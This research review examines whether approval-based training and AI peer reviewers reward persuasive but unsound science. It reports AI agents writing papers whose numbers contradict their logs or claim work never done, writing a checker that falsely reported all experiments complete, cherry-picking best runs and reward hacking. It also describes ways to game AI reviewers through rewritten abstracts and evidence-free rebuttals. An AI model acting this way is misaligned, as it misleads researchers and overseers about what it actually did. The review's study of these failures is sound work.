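Which style wins approval depends on who is judging. A hurried human may prefer a confident claim, while an AI reviewer looking for overclaiming may prefer a hedged one. A writing model trained on that reviewer's scores would probably learn to hedge. The premise that approval favours confident claims therefore needs rewording, since approval may favour whatever makes a claim hard to fault. Hedging lowers the chance that a paper states something false, but a paper that commits to very little is also harder to refute, and readers have to work harder to find out what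 its authors believe.

### Which studies changed the reward

Showing that approval training causes persuasive errors requires changing the reward and seeing whether the errors change. Most of these studies didn't do that. Liao and colleagues observed finished models and state that they cannot tell which part of training produced the defensive style. Huang and colleagues also observed finished models. Naboulsi followed models through training, but each stage changes the data, method and goal together, and the experiment that gave the clearest result altered only the prompt.

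The studies by Wen and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because both compared a model before and after training on stand-ins for human judgement. After that training, people accepted more wrong outputs in the first study, and papers with invented results scored slightly higher in the second. Neither study gave a copy of the model an equal amount of training on a different reward, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from rewarding approval and how much would have come from any further training on the task.

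OpenAI did change the reward when it added user ratings to GPT-4o's training, but it made other changes at the same time. Naboulsi also describes a 2026 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who trained a large model on 80 tasks chosen because their rewards could be exploited. The model's bad behaviour spread well beyond those tasks, but most standard checks rated it as well behaved as before. This is good evidence that a faulty reward can teach a general habit, although the rewards came from task scoring and the study did not look at citations.

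Training on checkable outcomes instead of approval can also produce confident errors if the scoring rewards guessing. Naboulsi cites 2025 work by Kalai and colleagues on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly scores better on average by guessing. If the test instead deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, the expected score from guessing, p − 0.25(1 − p), would be above zero only when p, the chance of being right, was above 20%.

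The missing experiment would be inexpensive to run on citations. A researcher could give two copies of one base model the same questions and the same amount of training. Training would reward one copy for the number of sources it cites, and the other for the number that software can confirm exist, with a penalty for those it can't. If the first copy invented many more citations than the second, the reward would be the cause. If both invented about the same number, instruction-following would be the better explanation, and changing the reward would do little to help.

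## What AI-written papers accepted at peer review contained

Human reviewers have accepted at least two papers produced mostly by AI agents, and their acceptance is the approval that matters most to many scientists' careers. The agents behind these two papers came from companies that wanted to show what their systems could do. The best evidence on whether such papers are sound comes from researchers who had agents write papers and then checked the papers against the code and logs.

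### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

Sakana AI, a company based in Tokyo, released a second version of The AI Scientist in 2025. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a paper in *Nature*, describe how it works:

1. It takes a broad topic from a user, proposes ideas and searches the literature, discarding ideas too close to existing work.
2. It writes and runs code, first for a simple prototype and later for the main experiments. It tries many variants, and a language model picks which ones to develop.
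3. It writes the paper, while a model that can read images comments on the figures.
4. A language model writes five separate reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

Approval can shape the findings before anyone reads the paper, because the model picks variants based on their performance and how good their plots look. The system repeats some experiments with different random starting points to guard against lucky results.

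Lu and colleagues tested the component that reviews papers, which they call the Automated Reviewer, on ICLR papers whose fate they knew. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. That matches the figure from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which two human committees judged the same submissions independently. But the AI and the humans make opposite mistakes. The table shows how often each disagreed with the conference's decision or, for the human committee, with the other committee:

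| Judge | Accepted a rejected paper | Rejected an accepted paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% |

The conference accepted about 44 of every 100 papers in the 2025 sample. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 37 of those 44, and about 29 of the 56 the conference rejected. Lu and colleagues point out that it had a higher F1 score than the human committees (0.67 versus 0.49). However, a rule that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61 on that sample.

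They also used the Automated Reviewer to compare papers from versions of The AI Scientist built on different models. Scores rose with newer models and with more computing time. Because the scores measure a lenient judge's approval, the gains can't show whether errors became rarer. The comparison stops at models from mid-2025.

Sakana AI tested AI-written papers on human reviewers with the consent of ICLR's leadership and the organisers of an ICLR 2025 workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better. It submitted three of the workshop's 43 papers. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. Two of the three scored too low for acceptance. The third scored 6 (weak accept), 7 (accept) and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and, according to Sakana AI, higher than the scores of 55% of the human-authored papers.

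Sakana AI then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed to do whatever the outcome. The company acknowledges in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers therefore never made a final decision and could in theory have rejected it. The organisers told Lu and colleagues that they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper.

The *Nature* paper lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 among the models the system uses. Both were released after the workshop's reviews, so older models must have produced the accepted paper.

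### A negative result where reviewers wanted one

The accepted paper was *Compositional Regularization: Unexpected Obstacles in Enhancing Neural Network Generalization*. The agent had tried changing how a neural network trains to help it handle new combinations of familiar parts, and reported that the change didn't help.

The workshop invites negative results, and the system's writing instructions included a version for this workshop that reflected that focus. The paper would be surprising if approval simply favoured exciting, novel-seeming findings. What wins approval seems to depend on who is judging, as it does with hedged and confident prose. The same agent might have written a different kind of paper for a venue whose reviewers wanted breakthroughs.

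A negative result can also be wrong, and this kind of error may take longer to detect than a false positive. If the method failed only because of a bug in the agent's code, readers who believed the paper would have no reason to try the method again, so nobody would discover the mistake.

Sakana AI's staff checked the code for all three papers, reviewed them as if for the main ICLR conference, and concluded that none was good enough. One paper wrongly credited the LSTM, a type of neural network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow. Lu and colleagues list other common failures of the system, including code that doesn't implement the main idea correctly and figures that appear twice. In 2025 the company thought all three papers might deserve a place at the workshop, but in *Nature* the team says only one did.

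Its staff had also filtered the agent's output at every stage. They chose the final three papers partly by checking that the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, which is more than a workshop reviewer would normally do. The reviewers never saw the system's worst papers, so the experiment couldn't test whether they would have caught them.

### How much an acceptance proves

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three papers has a 70% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. On average, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted, compared with one of Sakana AI's three. Three papers are far too few to establish a difference, since one success in three attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%.

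*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons to treat blind review as weak evidence. In the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate papers cheaply, submit many of them and report only the acceptances.

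Sakana AI disclosed how many papers it submitted. Lu and colleagues argue that human filtering made no difference to the three papers, since an unfiltered system would have written the same three along with others, at greater expense. This is a fair answer to doubts that an AI wrote them. But the effect of such agents on the literature depends on how many bad papers they produce for each good one, and people had already removed the bad ones.

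The workshop's other 40 papers provide a comparison for scores but not for errors, because Sakana AI's staff checked the code behind only their own three papers. A similar check of the human papers might also have found many mistakes.

According to Intology, a paper by its AI agent Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Kirgis and colleagues are inconsistent about how much people contributed. In one place they limit the human role to preparing the manuscript, and in another they add internal review and the rebuttal, which is the reply to reviewers' criticisms. A good rebuttal can raise a paper's scores, so some of Zochi's success may be due to human help.

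Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference, used AI systems as authors and reviewers. Acceptance there is even weaker evidence about what human reviewers would approve, because it depends partly on which papers AI reviewers rate highly.

### Inside the first AI Scientist's papers

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, ran the agent's first version on GPT-4o and asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They found wrong or invented numbers in four of the agent's seven papers. Liu and colleagues cite this evaluation.

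One experiment concerned cross-validation, in which researchers split their data into several parts and rotate which parts they use for training and which for testing. The agent was studying a variant that saves energy by stopping early. It planned to try stopping after two, three, four or five rounds, but used two every time. It also never reran the standard method for comparison, and the variant appeared more accurate, an impossible result because by design it can only save energy.

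In another paper, the agent claimed success because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up. Its literature searches were also poor. It classed all twelve ideas as novel, including some well-known techniques.

The AI Scientist's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, but it missed the flawed results, the repeated text and the missing sections. It often complained that the experiments used one small dataset, which Beel and colleagues, not the agent, had chosen. An author who revised a paper to satisfy this reviewer would have added datasets and could have left the wrong numbers in place. The reviewer was much harsher than the version described in *Nature*, and it also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that a conference had accepted.

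Beel and colleagues tested one topic with one dataset and a 2024 model, and they regard the problems as technical ones that later systems will probably solve.

### Papers that fail an integrity check

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a good follow-up would have to achieve. This produced 15 research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. The agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both from September 2026, but no Google model.

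Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a full list of the conditions it had to meet. One condition was that every number in the paper must trace back to a log entry. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before finishing.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the text claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

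Lee and colleagues describe the 114 papers as not honest, but their standard was strict. Each paper had to meet every one of its integrity conditions, about 18 on average. An agent that met each condition 95% of the time would meet all 18 in only about 40% of its papers.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to see how the agents went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from that same program, so the checker reported that all 41 were complete and would have reported the same on every rerun.

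The judge was also an AI, a copy of GPT-6 Astra with access to the papers, code and logs. Each paper took an average of about 14 hours to write and about 28 minutes to judge. This supports the argument that AI checking can keep up with AI writing, at least when authors provide their full records and a specialist has specified what to check.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

The benchmark's creators released every agent's files, so other researchers could examine the failures. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) analysed the judge's verdicts condition by condition. Conditions on whether the paper matched its code were not met 52% of the time, and those on whether numbers traced to the records were not met 38% of the time. Conditions designed to catch cheating, such as typing in results by hand, were not met only about 1% of the time. Typical failures were a paper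 that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and one that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then examined individual numbers by hand. Of 211 numbers given as results, 53 lacked support. Only six of those were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measurement or run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are of this second kind. In one paper, the score reported for the agent's new method belonged to the baseline it was meant to beat. In another, a number given as a result matched only the time that a step of the program had taken.

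Searching the files for each number misses most of these mistakes. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers because they appeared somewhere in the files. Claude Opus 5.5 did better when given the same evidence as the human annotators, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misplaced numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that asks whether a number belongs to the result that the sentence describes. It works like this:

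1. It finds every entry in the result files that matches the number after rounding.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the entry in the file, and gives the pair a score.
3. It repeats the search with ten slightly different, wrong numbers. The number passes only if its score is at least 0.12 and beats all ten.

The score for a pair is

score = words in common / √(words in either × words in the sentence)

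counting only words with content. Suppose that the sentence has nine such words, the label has four, and they share three. Ten different words then appear in one or the other, and the score is 3 / √(10 × 9) = 0.32, well above the threshold. In one of the real papers, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't accept it.

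Of 85 numbers the checker accepted, human annotators agreed on 78. It also leaves about two thirds of supported numbers unconfirmed, so a number that fails isn't necessarily wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran it on the 99 papers it could process, and the agents differed widely:

| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Numbers the checker confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
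| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 98% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90% | 14% |
| The other six | 0 | 54–67% | 8–17% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because the AI judge rated it nearly as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the checker could confirm few of its numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the judge looked at only a few headline numbers, which the model reported correctly, and that many of the others are hard to trace. If they are right, this is a small example of a paper that satisfies its judge by being correct in the parts the judge checks, but is less reliable elsewhere.

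GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers along with everyone else's, so it might have favoured its own. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It also ranked OpenAI's agents above the others, so favouritism probably doesn't explain their lead. But it passed 12 of the 30, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, so the figure of 114 failures depends a good deal on the judge.

The labels record where a number came from, but not whether the mistake made the agent's method look better. Careless bookkeeping should produce errors in both directions, while pressure to impress should produce mostly flattering ones. There is some evidence of flattering errors elsewhere. In InnovationEval, a 2026 test cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed this barely or not at all. Little of the claimed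 improvement remained after the researchers corrected for this selection.

It would also help to know how human papers would do on the same check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of some 250,000 p-values in psychology, in which about half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match the other reported figures. Even *Into the Unknown* has inconsistencies. Its main results cover 135 papers from nine agents, but the 64 runs its authors inspected come from a pool of 105. It also calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only agent to pass the integrity check, although GPT-6 Astra passed more often. These passages are probably left over from an earlier round with seven agents. A strict judge with access to the records might well fail that paper too, so the 114 failures don't show that agents are less careful than people.

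### Two papers graded by people who knew the question

Kirgis and colleagues took the main research question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results in place of blind reviewers.

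On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 (reject) and the other a 1 (strong reject). The agents did the engineering almost without help, running hundreds of experiments and fixing problems as they arose. Their judgement was worse: they tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them quickly, and spent less than half of the budget. David Africa, one of the graders, called the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

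The agents didn't inflate their findings. They began with the more marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. In one run, the agent abandoned the paper's main claim after a fairer comparison with a rival method overturned it. Subagents, the copies to which the main agent delegated tasks, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught it each time. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, though 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered an earlier question about it had expected the agents to cherry-pick results.

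This is evidence against agents drifting towards whatever reviewers will like, but the finding depends on what counts as reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues use the term only for misleading a reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. Some of their co-authors thought that settling early on a negative result came close to reward hacking. One agent tried a few signals inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which the grader Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". That conclusion is also an overclaim, and a paper that makes it could suit a workshop that invites negative results.

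The agents also responded to approval signals in smaller ways. They sent drafts to several AI reviewing tools, gave too much weight to the most lenient one, and cited its verdict in their final reports. When other reviewers criticised the basis of a paper, the agents added caveats and narrowed the claims until the text was accurate, but they didn't change the research design, so the paper still didn't answer the question. Liao and colleagues saw similar hedging in OpenAI's newer models.

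Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, but these results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Who found the flaws, and how soon

| Papers | Who checked them | What they had | How soon they found flaws |
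| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI Scientist's three workshop papers | Sakana AI's own staff | Papers and code | Before the company announced the result |
| Seven papers from the first AI Scientist | Beel and colleagues | Papers and code | During the study, about half a year after the agent's release |
| 135 papers from *Into the Unknown* | GPT-6 Astra | Papers, code and logs | About 28 minutes per paper |
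| Numbers from 18 of those papers | Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Papers and result files | In the same month as the benchmark's paper |
| Two papers on unpublished questions | Authors of the original papers | Papers, and months of work on the same question | Within days |

These times are short because the checkers had selected the papers for checking and knew that an AI had written them. Most also had the code or the result files. In the test by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor did little better than guessing when it had only the manuscript, which is all that most readers of a published paper have.

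The times also don't show how long errors went undetected in the literature, because almost none of these papers entered it. Sakana AI withdrew its accepted paper, and the others were test material. Zochi's paper is the exception, and has been in the ACL proceedings since 2025, so any error in it could have been misleading readers for more than a year.

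## Do AI reviewers reward presentation and insistence over soundness?

An author can give a draft to an AI reviewer and revise it until the score improves, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did something similar. This makes a paper sounder only if soundness is what raises the score.

### What an AI reviewer learns to score

Developers build AI reviewers either by writing a prompt for a general-purpose model or by training a model on past reviews. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained one on past reviews. They call reviewing a "non-verifiable problem" with one partly verifiable outcome, the numerical rating. To verify a rating, they compare it with the average score that human reviewers gave the same paper:

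reward for the score = exp(−(model's score − human average)² / 2σ²)

σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two scores move apart. Like ProReviewer's reward, this one penalises a model for acting on a flaw that the human reviewers missed, but it falls faster. With σ at 1, a score 4 points below the human average gets a reward near 0, compared with 0.56 under ProReviewer's rule.

A reward based on scores can also teach a model to give every paper a middling score. Many papers in the training data had human averages between 5 and 6. With σ at 1, a model that gave every paper a 5.5 would receive a reward of at least 0.88 on each of those. Zeng and colleagues saw ratings collapse to around 6 when they skipped initial training on example reviews. They kept that stage and gave more weight to papers with very high or very low scores.

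Rewarding only the score led to generic reviews with little analysis, so the researchers added another reward. Another language model compares the review with a reference, such as a summary of what the human reviewers wrote, and awards a point if it rates the new review higher. Its criteria include factual accuracy, completeness and clarity, but no part of the reward depends on whether the reviewed paper's findings hold.

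Most studies of AI reviewers' faults have tested general-purpose models prompted to review papers. These studies therefore can't show whether training on human scores would reduce or worsen those faults.

### Why the type of fault matters

An AI reviewer may be lenient, scoring papers higher in general than human reviewers do. It may have a presentation bias, so that rewording a paper changes its score although the research is the same. It may also be sycophantic, raising a score because the author objected, even without new evidence.

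Suppose a sound paper deserves a 6 and an unsound one deserves a 5. A reviewer that adds 2 points to every score gives them an 8 and a 7, and a conference with room for one paper still picks the sound one. Now suppose the reviewer instead adds 0.6 to the unsound paper's score for polished wording and another 0.6 for a confident rebuttal. The unsound paper gets 6.2 and ranks above the sound one, which still has a 6.

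If both authors had polished their papers and argued with the reviewer, the papers' ranking would have stayed the same. Presentation bias and sycophancy therefore do the most harm when researchers with weak papers exploit them more than others do. Leniency does the most harm at venues with a fixed pass mark, where it lets in more papers of every kind.

### Lenient scores

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, compared AI and human scores for 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They used the versions that the conference's reviewers had read, because later versions may already have fixed the problems that reviewers pointed out. The models date from 2025:

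| Reviewer | Average score | Papers the conference accepted | Papers it rejected | Correlation with the human average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 5.18 | 3.65 | – |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 |

GPT-5 scored papers about 2.5 points higher than the human reviewers did but ranked them in a similar order, so a conference could correct for its leniency by raising the pass mark. No pass mark would help with Llama 4 or Qwen3, which gave nearly every paper about an 8 and so barely ranked them.

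The comparison also flatters the human reviewers, since the conference based its decisions partly on their scores.

GPT-5's comments were a better guide to a paper's weaknesses than its scores. Fichtl and colleagues sorted the human reviewers' criticisms by seriousness and found that GPT-5 raised 46% of the essential ones and 12% of the minor ones. Its reviews contained a median of 36 criticisms, compared with 11 for a human reviewer. After adjusting for that difference, the researchers found that GPT-5 covered about as many of the human criticisms as another human reviewer would have.

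Developers can also change how lenient a model is with a few words in the prompt. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) had gpt-oss-120b review 1,963 papers from ICLR 2025 in different roles. With a neutral prompt, the model's decisions to accept or reject matched the conference's 71% of the time. When told to be permissive, it accepted too many papers and agreement fell to 47%. When told to be critical, it rejected too many and agreed 54% of the time. Combining the reviews from all the roles worked best, reaching 81.8% agreement, close to the average human reviewer's 83.9%.

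### Rewording a paper without changing the research

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) tests presentation bias directly by comparing AI reviewers' scores for 60 ICLR 2026 submissions before and after rewording. A language model rewrote each paper without running any new experiments, and no person checked the rewrites. Across 24 combinations of four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models and three AI reviewers (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. The rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination.

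The 0.45 average may overstate the effect of ordinary polishing, because one of the four prompts openly told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the paper's results didn't support. Those additions made the papers less sound, so a reviewer who checked the text against the results should have lowered their scores.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, tested something closer to ordinary polishing by having a model rephrase human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving the content. The average score from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text.

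In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (June 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether rewriting only the abstract, about 3.5% of a conference paper's text, could raise AI review scores. They took 80 rejected papers, had people rewrite half of the abstracts and AI agents the other half, and collected eight AI reviews of each paper before the rewrite and eight after. The average score rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the papers. Among those papers, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

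The figure of 1.31 leaves out every paper for which the rewriting failed. If those papers gained nothing, the average gain over all papers would be about 0.5 with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT, in line with the 0.45 that Baumann and colleagues found.

Some of the successes must also be luck, because a test at the 5% level counts one paper in 20 as a success even when the rewrite has no effect. The researchers counted the best of three kinds of rewrite, and three independent tries would raise that rate to about 14%. The observed 38% is well above this, so most of the effect is probably real.

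The scores for separate criteria are more worrying than the overall gain, because AI reviewers raised their ratings of the papers' soundness and contribution more than their ratings of the presentation, although only the abstract was different. One of the three kinds of rewrite exaggerated the paper's claims, but the kind that kept the meaning also raised scores. The measured fluency of the abstracts hardly changed, so the reviewers weren't just rewarding smoother prose.

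The rewrites succeeded with more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, and with fewer than 30% of the borderline ones. Part of this difference could be regression to the mean, since some papers get a very low score partly by bad luck and would tend to score higher on a second reading even if the abstract hadn't changed.

The effect was weaker on 20 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, which are about twice as long. Rewriting succeeded for four of the 20 with Gemini 3 Flash, with a gain of 0.66, and for one with GPT 5.4 Mini. The effect may have been weaker because an abstract is a smaller part of a longer paper, but the papers were also probably stronger to begin with, since the journal had accepted all 20.

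### Cautious wording

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested tone separately in *When AI reviews science*. They took 100 papers from ICLR 2025, made the main claims more cautious, more neutral or bolder, and had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 review every version. The cautious versions lost 0.39 points on average. The neutral versions scored about the same as the originals, and the bold ones slightly lower, by 0.10 with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT.

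This is weak support for the idea that AI reviewers favour confident claims, since extra confidence did not raise scores. It also seems to conflict with Liao and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers gave higher scores to hedged text. However, the two experiments added different kinds of caution. Wang and colleagues made the papers' claims more tentative, whereas the models that Liao and colleagues tested added qualifications that answered objections a reviewer might raise. AI reviewers may lower a paper's score when it sounds unsure but raise it when the paper anticipates a criticism.

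Li, Gu and colleagues found that the AI reviewer gave lower scores to human-written papers whose abstracts contained more words about problems such as bias, risk and attacks. Five per cent of the human-written papers never reached the pass mark, even after five rounds of revision in response to the AI's comments. The conference reviewers had given those papers middling scores, and ICLR had accepted one of them. If the pattern holds more widely, AI reviewers could hold back papers that expose weaknesses in earlier work, which are the papers a field needs to detect unsound science sooner. The evidence is only a correlation between keyword counts and scores in a sample of 100 human-written papers.

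### Papers with invented results

Rewriting experiments show that a paper's score can change while the research stays the same, but they don't show that unsound papers get accepted. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test of whether they do. It used GPT-5 to write papers about experiments that nobody had run, with made-up data and several styles of persuasive presentation. The only reviewers were three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1).

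The researchers set the pass mark using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, so that the AI reviewers would accept about the same share as the conference did, 32%. At that mark, the AI reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the style. Papers claiming spectacular improvements were accepted most often. The widely quoted figure of 82% comes from the same papers at a slightly lower pass mark, 6.67 instead of 7. With three reviewers giving whole-number scores, the two marks differ by one point from one reviewer.

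These results are probably due more to missing information than to a preference for good presentation. The reviewers saw only the text, which was also not enough for the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested. Jiang and colleagues had no plainly written fabricated papers for comparison, so their experiment can't show how much the persuasive style affected the results.

The reviewers can't blame missing information for what they did with their own suspicions.

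At least one of the three models raised integrity concerns about 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers, depending on the style. Most of these warnings came from o3, which still gave passing scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it had flagged. The other two models also often passed papers they had flagged, but they rarely raised concerns, so their figures are based on far fewer papers.

Asking AI reviewers to check for fabrication as part of the review led to more warnings but not stricter scores. Among 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, while the share accepted rose from 28% to 44%. The published figures combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved.

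Jiang and colleagues suggest that a venue should not accept a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. How well this works depends on how many flags are correct. With the fabrication check, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones. If 50 of a conference's 1,000 submissions were fabricated, o3 would flag about 41 of them and about 427 real papers. Senior reviewers would have to look at nearly half of the submissions, and about one flag in 11 would be correct.

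Li, Gu and colleagues took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write 100 papers on the same topics, with predicted results in place of experiments. A review system built on DeepSeek-R1 accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. Average scores differed by only 0.28 points (6.21 against 5.94), but most scores were close to the pass mark of 6, so a small difference decided the outcome for many papers. A 0.45-point gain from rewriting could likewise change a decision.

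DeepSeek made both the models that wrote the papers and the model that judged them, and language models tend to prefer their own output. The researchers repeated the reviews with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small Gemini 2.5 model and saw the same pattern, so this preference can't fully explain it.

Human readers mostly disagreed with the AI reviewer. Li, Gu and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer most favored the AI-written paper and asked people which paper was better. People chose the human-written one in 57% of cases and the AI-written one in 33%. The figures are weak evidence of how often people and the AI reviewer would disagree over the whole set, because the sample was small and the researchers had picked the pairs where the AI reviewer was most likely to be wrong.

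### Rebuttals without evidence

Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested how AI reviewers respond to insistence alone. After Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 had reviewed the 100 papers, the researchers sent each model a confident rebuttal that rejected its criticisms but offered no new evidence. Scores rose by an average of 0.53 points, 0.42 with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT. At least 81% of the papers received higher scores, and none received lower ones. Rejected papers gained about as much as those chosen for the conference's most prestigious slots.

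The experiment lacks two useful controls. The first is asking the model to reconsider without giving it a reply, since a second look alone might raise scores. The second is giving it a reply with good evidence, to show whether it responds more to evidence than to confidence. Without these controls, it's hard to say how much of the 0.53 comes from the insistence.

AI reviewers are also sometimes right to give way when an author objects, because some of their criticisms are incorrect, as Kim and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models changed their answers in 58% of cases when challenged, but went from a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15%. However, a reply that contains no evidence gives the reviewer no new reason to believe the criticism was wrong.

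Sahu and colleagues measured the effect of rebuttals on accuracy. A language model played the author and answered the most serious criticisms of each paper. It had to refer to the reviews or the literature, and it could promise changes such as releasing code. The AI reviewers then made their decisions again. Their F1 scores, measured against the conference's real decisions, fell for all three of the main reviewer roles:

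| Role given to the AI reviewer | Before the rebuttal | After the rebuttal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theorist | 71.9 | 63.6 |
| Teacher, focused on clarity | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| Empiricist | 70.7 | 60.4 |

The drop came from accepting more papers that the conference had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suggest sycophancy may be the cause but didn't test this. The conference made its decisions after reading replies from the real authors, while the AI reviewers read different replies. A promise to add an experiment might also persuade a human reviewer, and for good reason if the author keeps the promise.

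The effects of wording and insistence are large enough to matter for ranking papers. In the comparison by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones on average. If an average rejected paper gained 0.45 from rewriting and another 0.53 from a reply without evidence, it would pass the average accepted paper whose author had done neither. This is only a rough guide, because the three figures come from different models and papers and the two gains may not combine fully. But it suggests that a conference that ranked papers by AI scores would reward authors for effort unrelated to their research.

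### Would human reviewers do better?

Human reviewers also respond to style, reputation and persistence, so a fault in AI reviewers matters most where people would have done better. Only some of the experiments included people, and few of those had people judge the altered or invented papers:

| Study | AI reviewers | What people judged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL | The same 50 papers |
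| Sahu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | The same papers, but not the AI-written rebuttals |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The original papers, but not the rewritten ones |
| Li, Gu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, with checks on three other models | 15 pairs of AI-written and human-written papers |
| Jiang and colleagues | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 | Real papers used to set the pass mark, but not the fabricated ones |
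| Li, Zhang and colleagues | GPT 5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash | None of the rewritten abstracts |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, GPT 5.1 | None of the altered papers or rebuttals |

The evidence therefore includes a direct comparison with human reviewers for leniency and a small one for presentation bias, but none for sycophancy. Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that a human expert would judge a paper the same after its abstract changed, but they didn't ask any experts. A clearer abstract might well raise a human score too.

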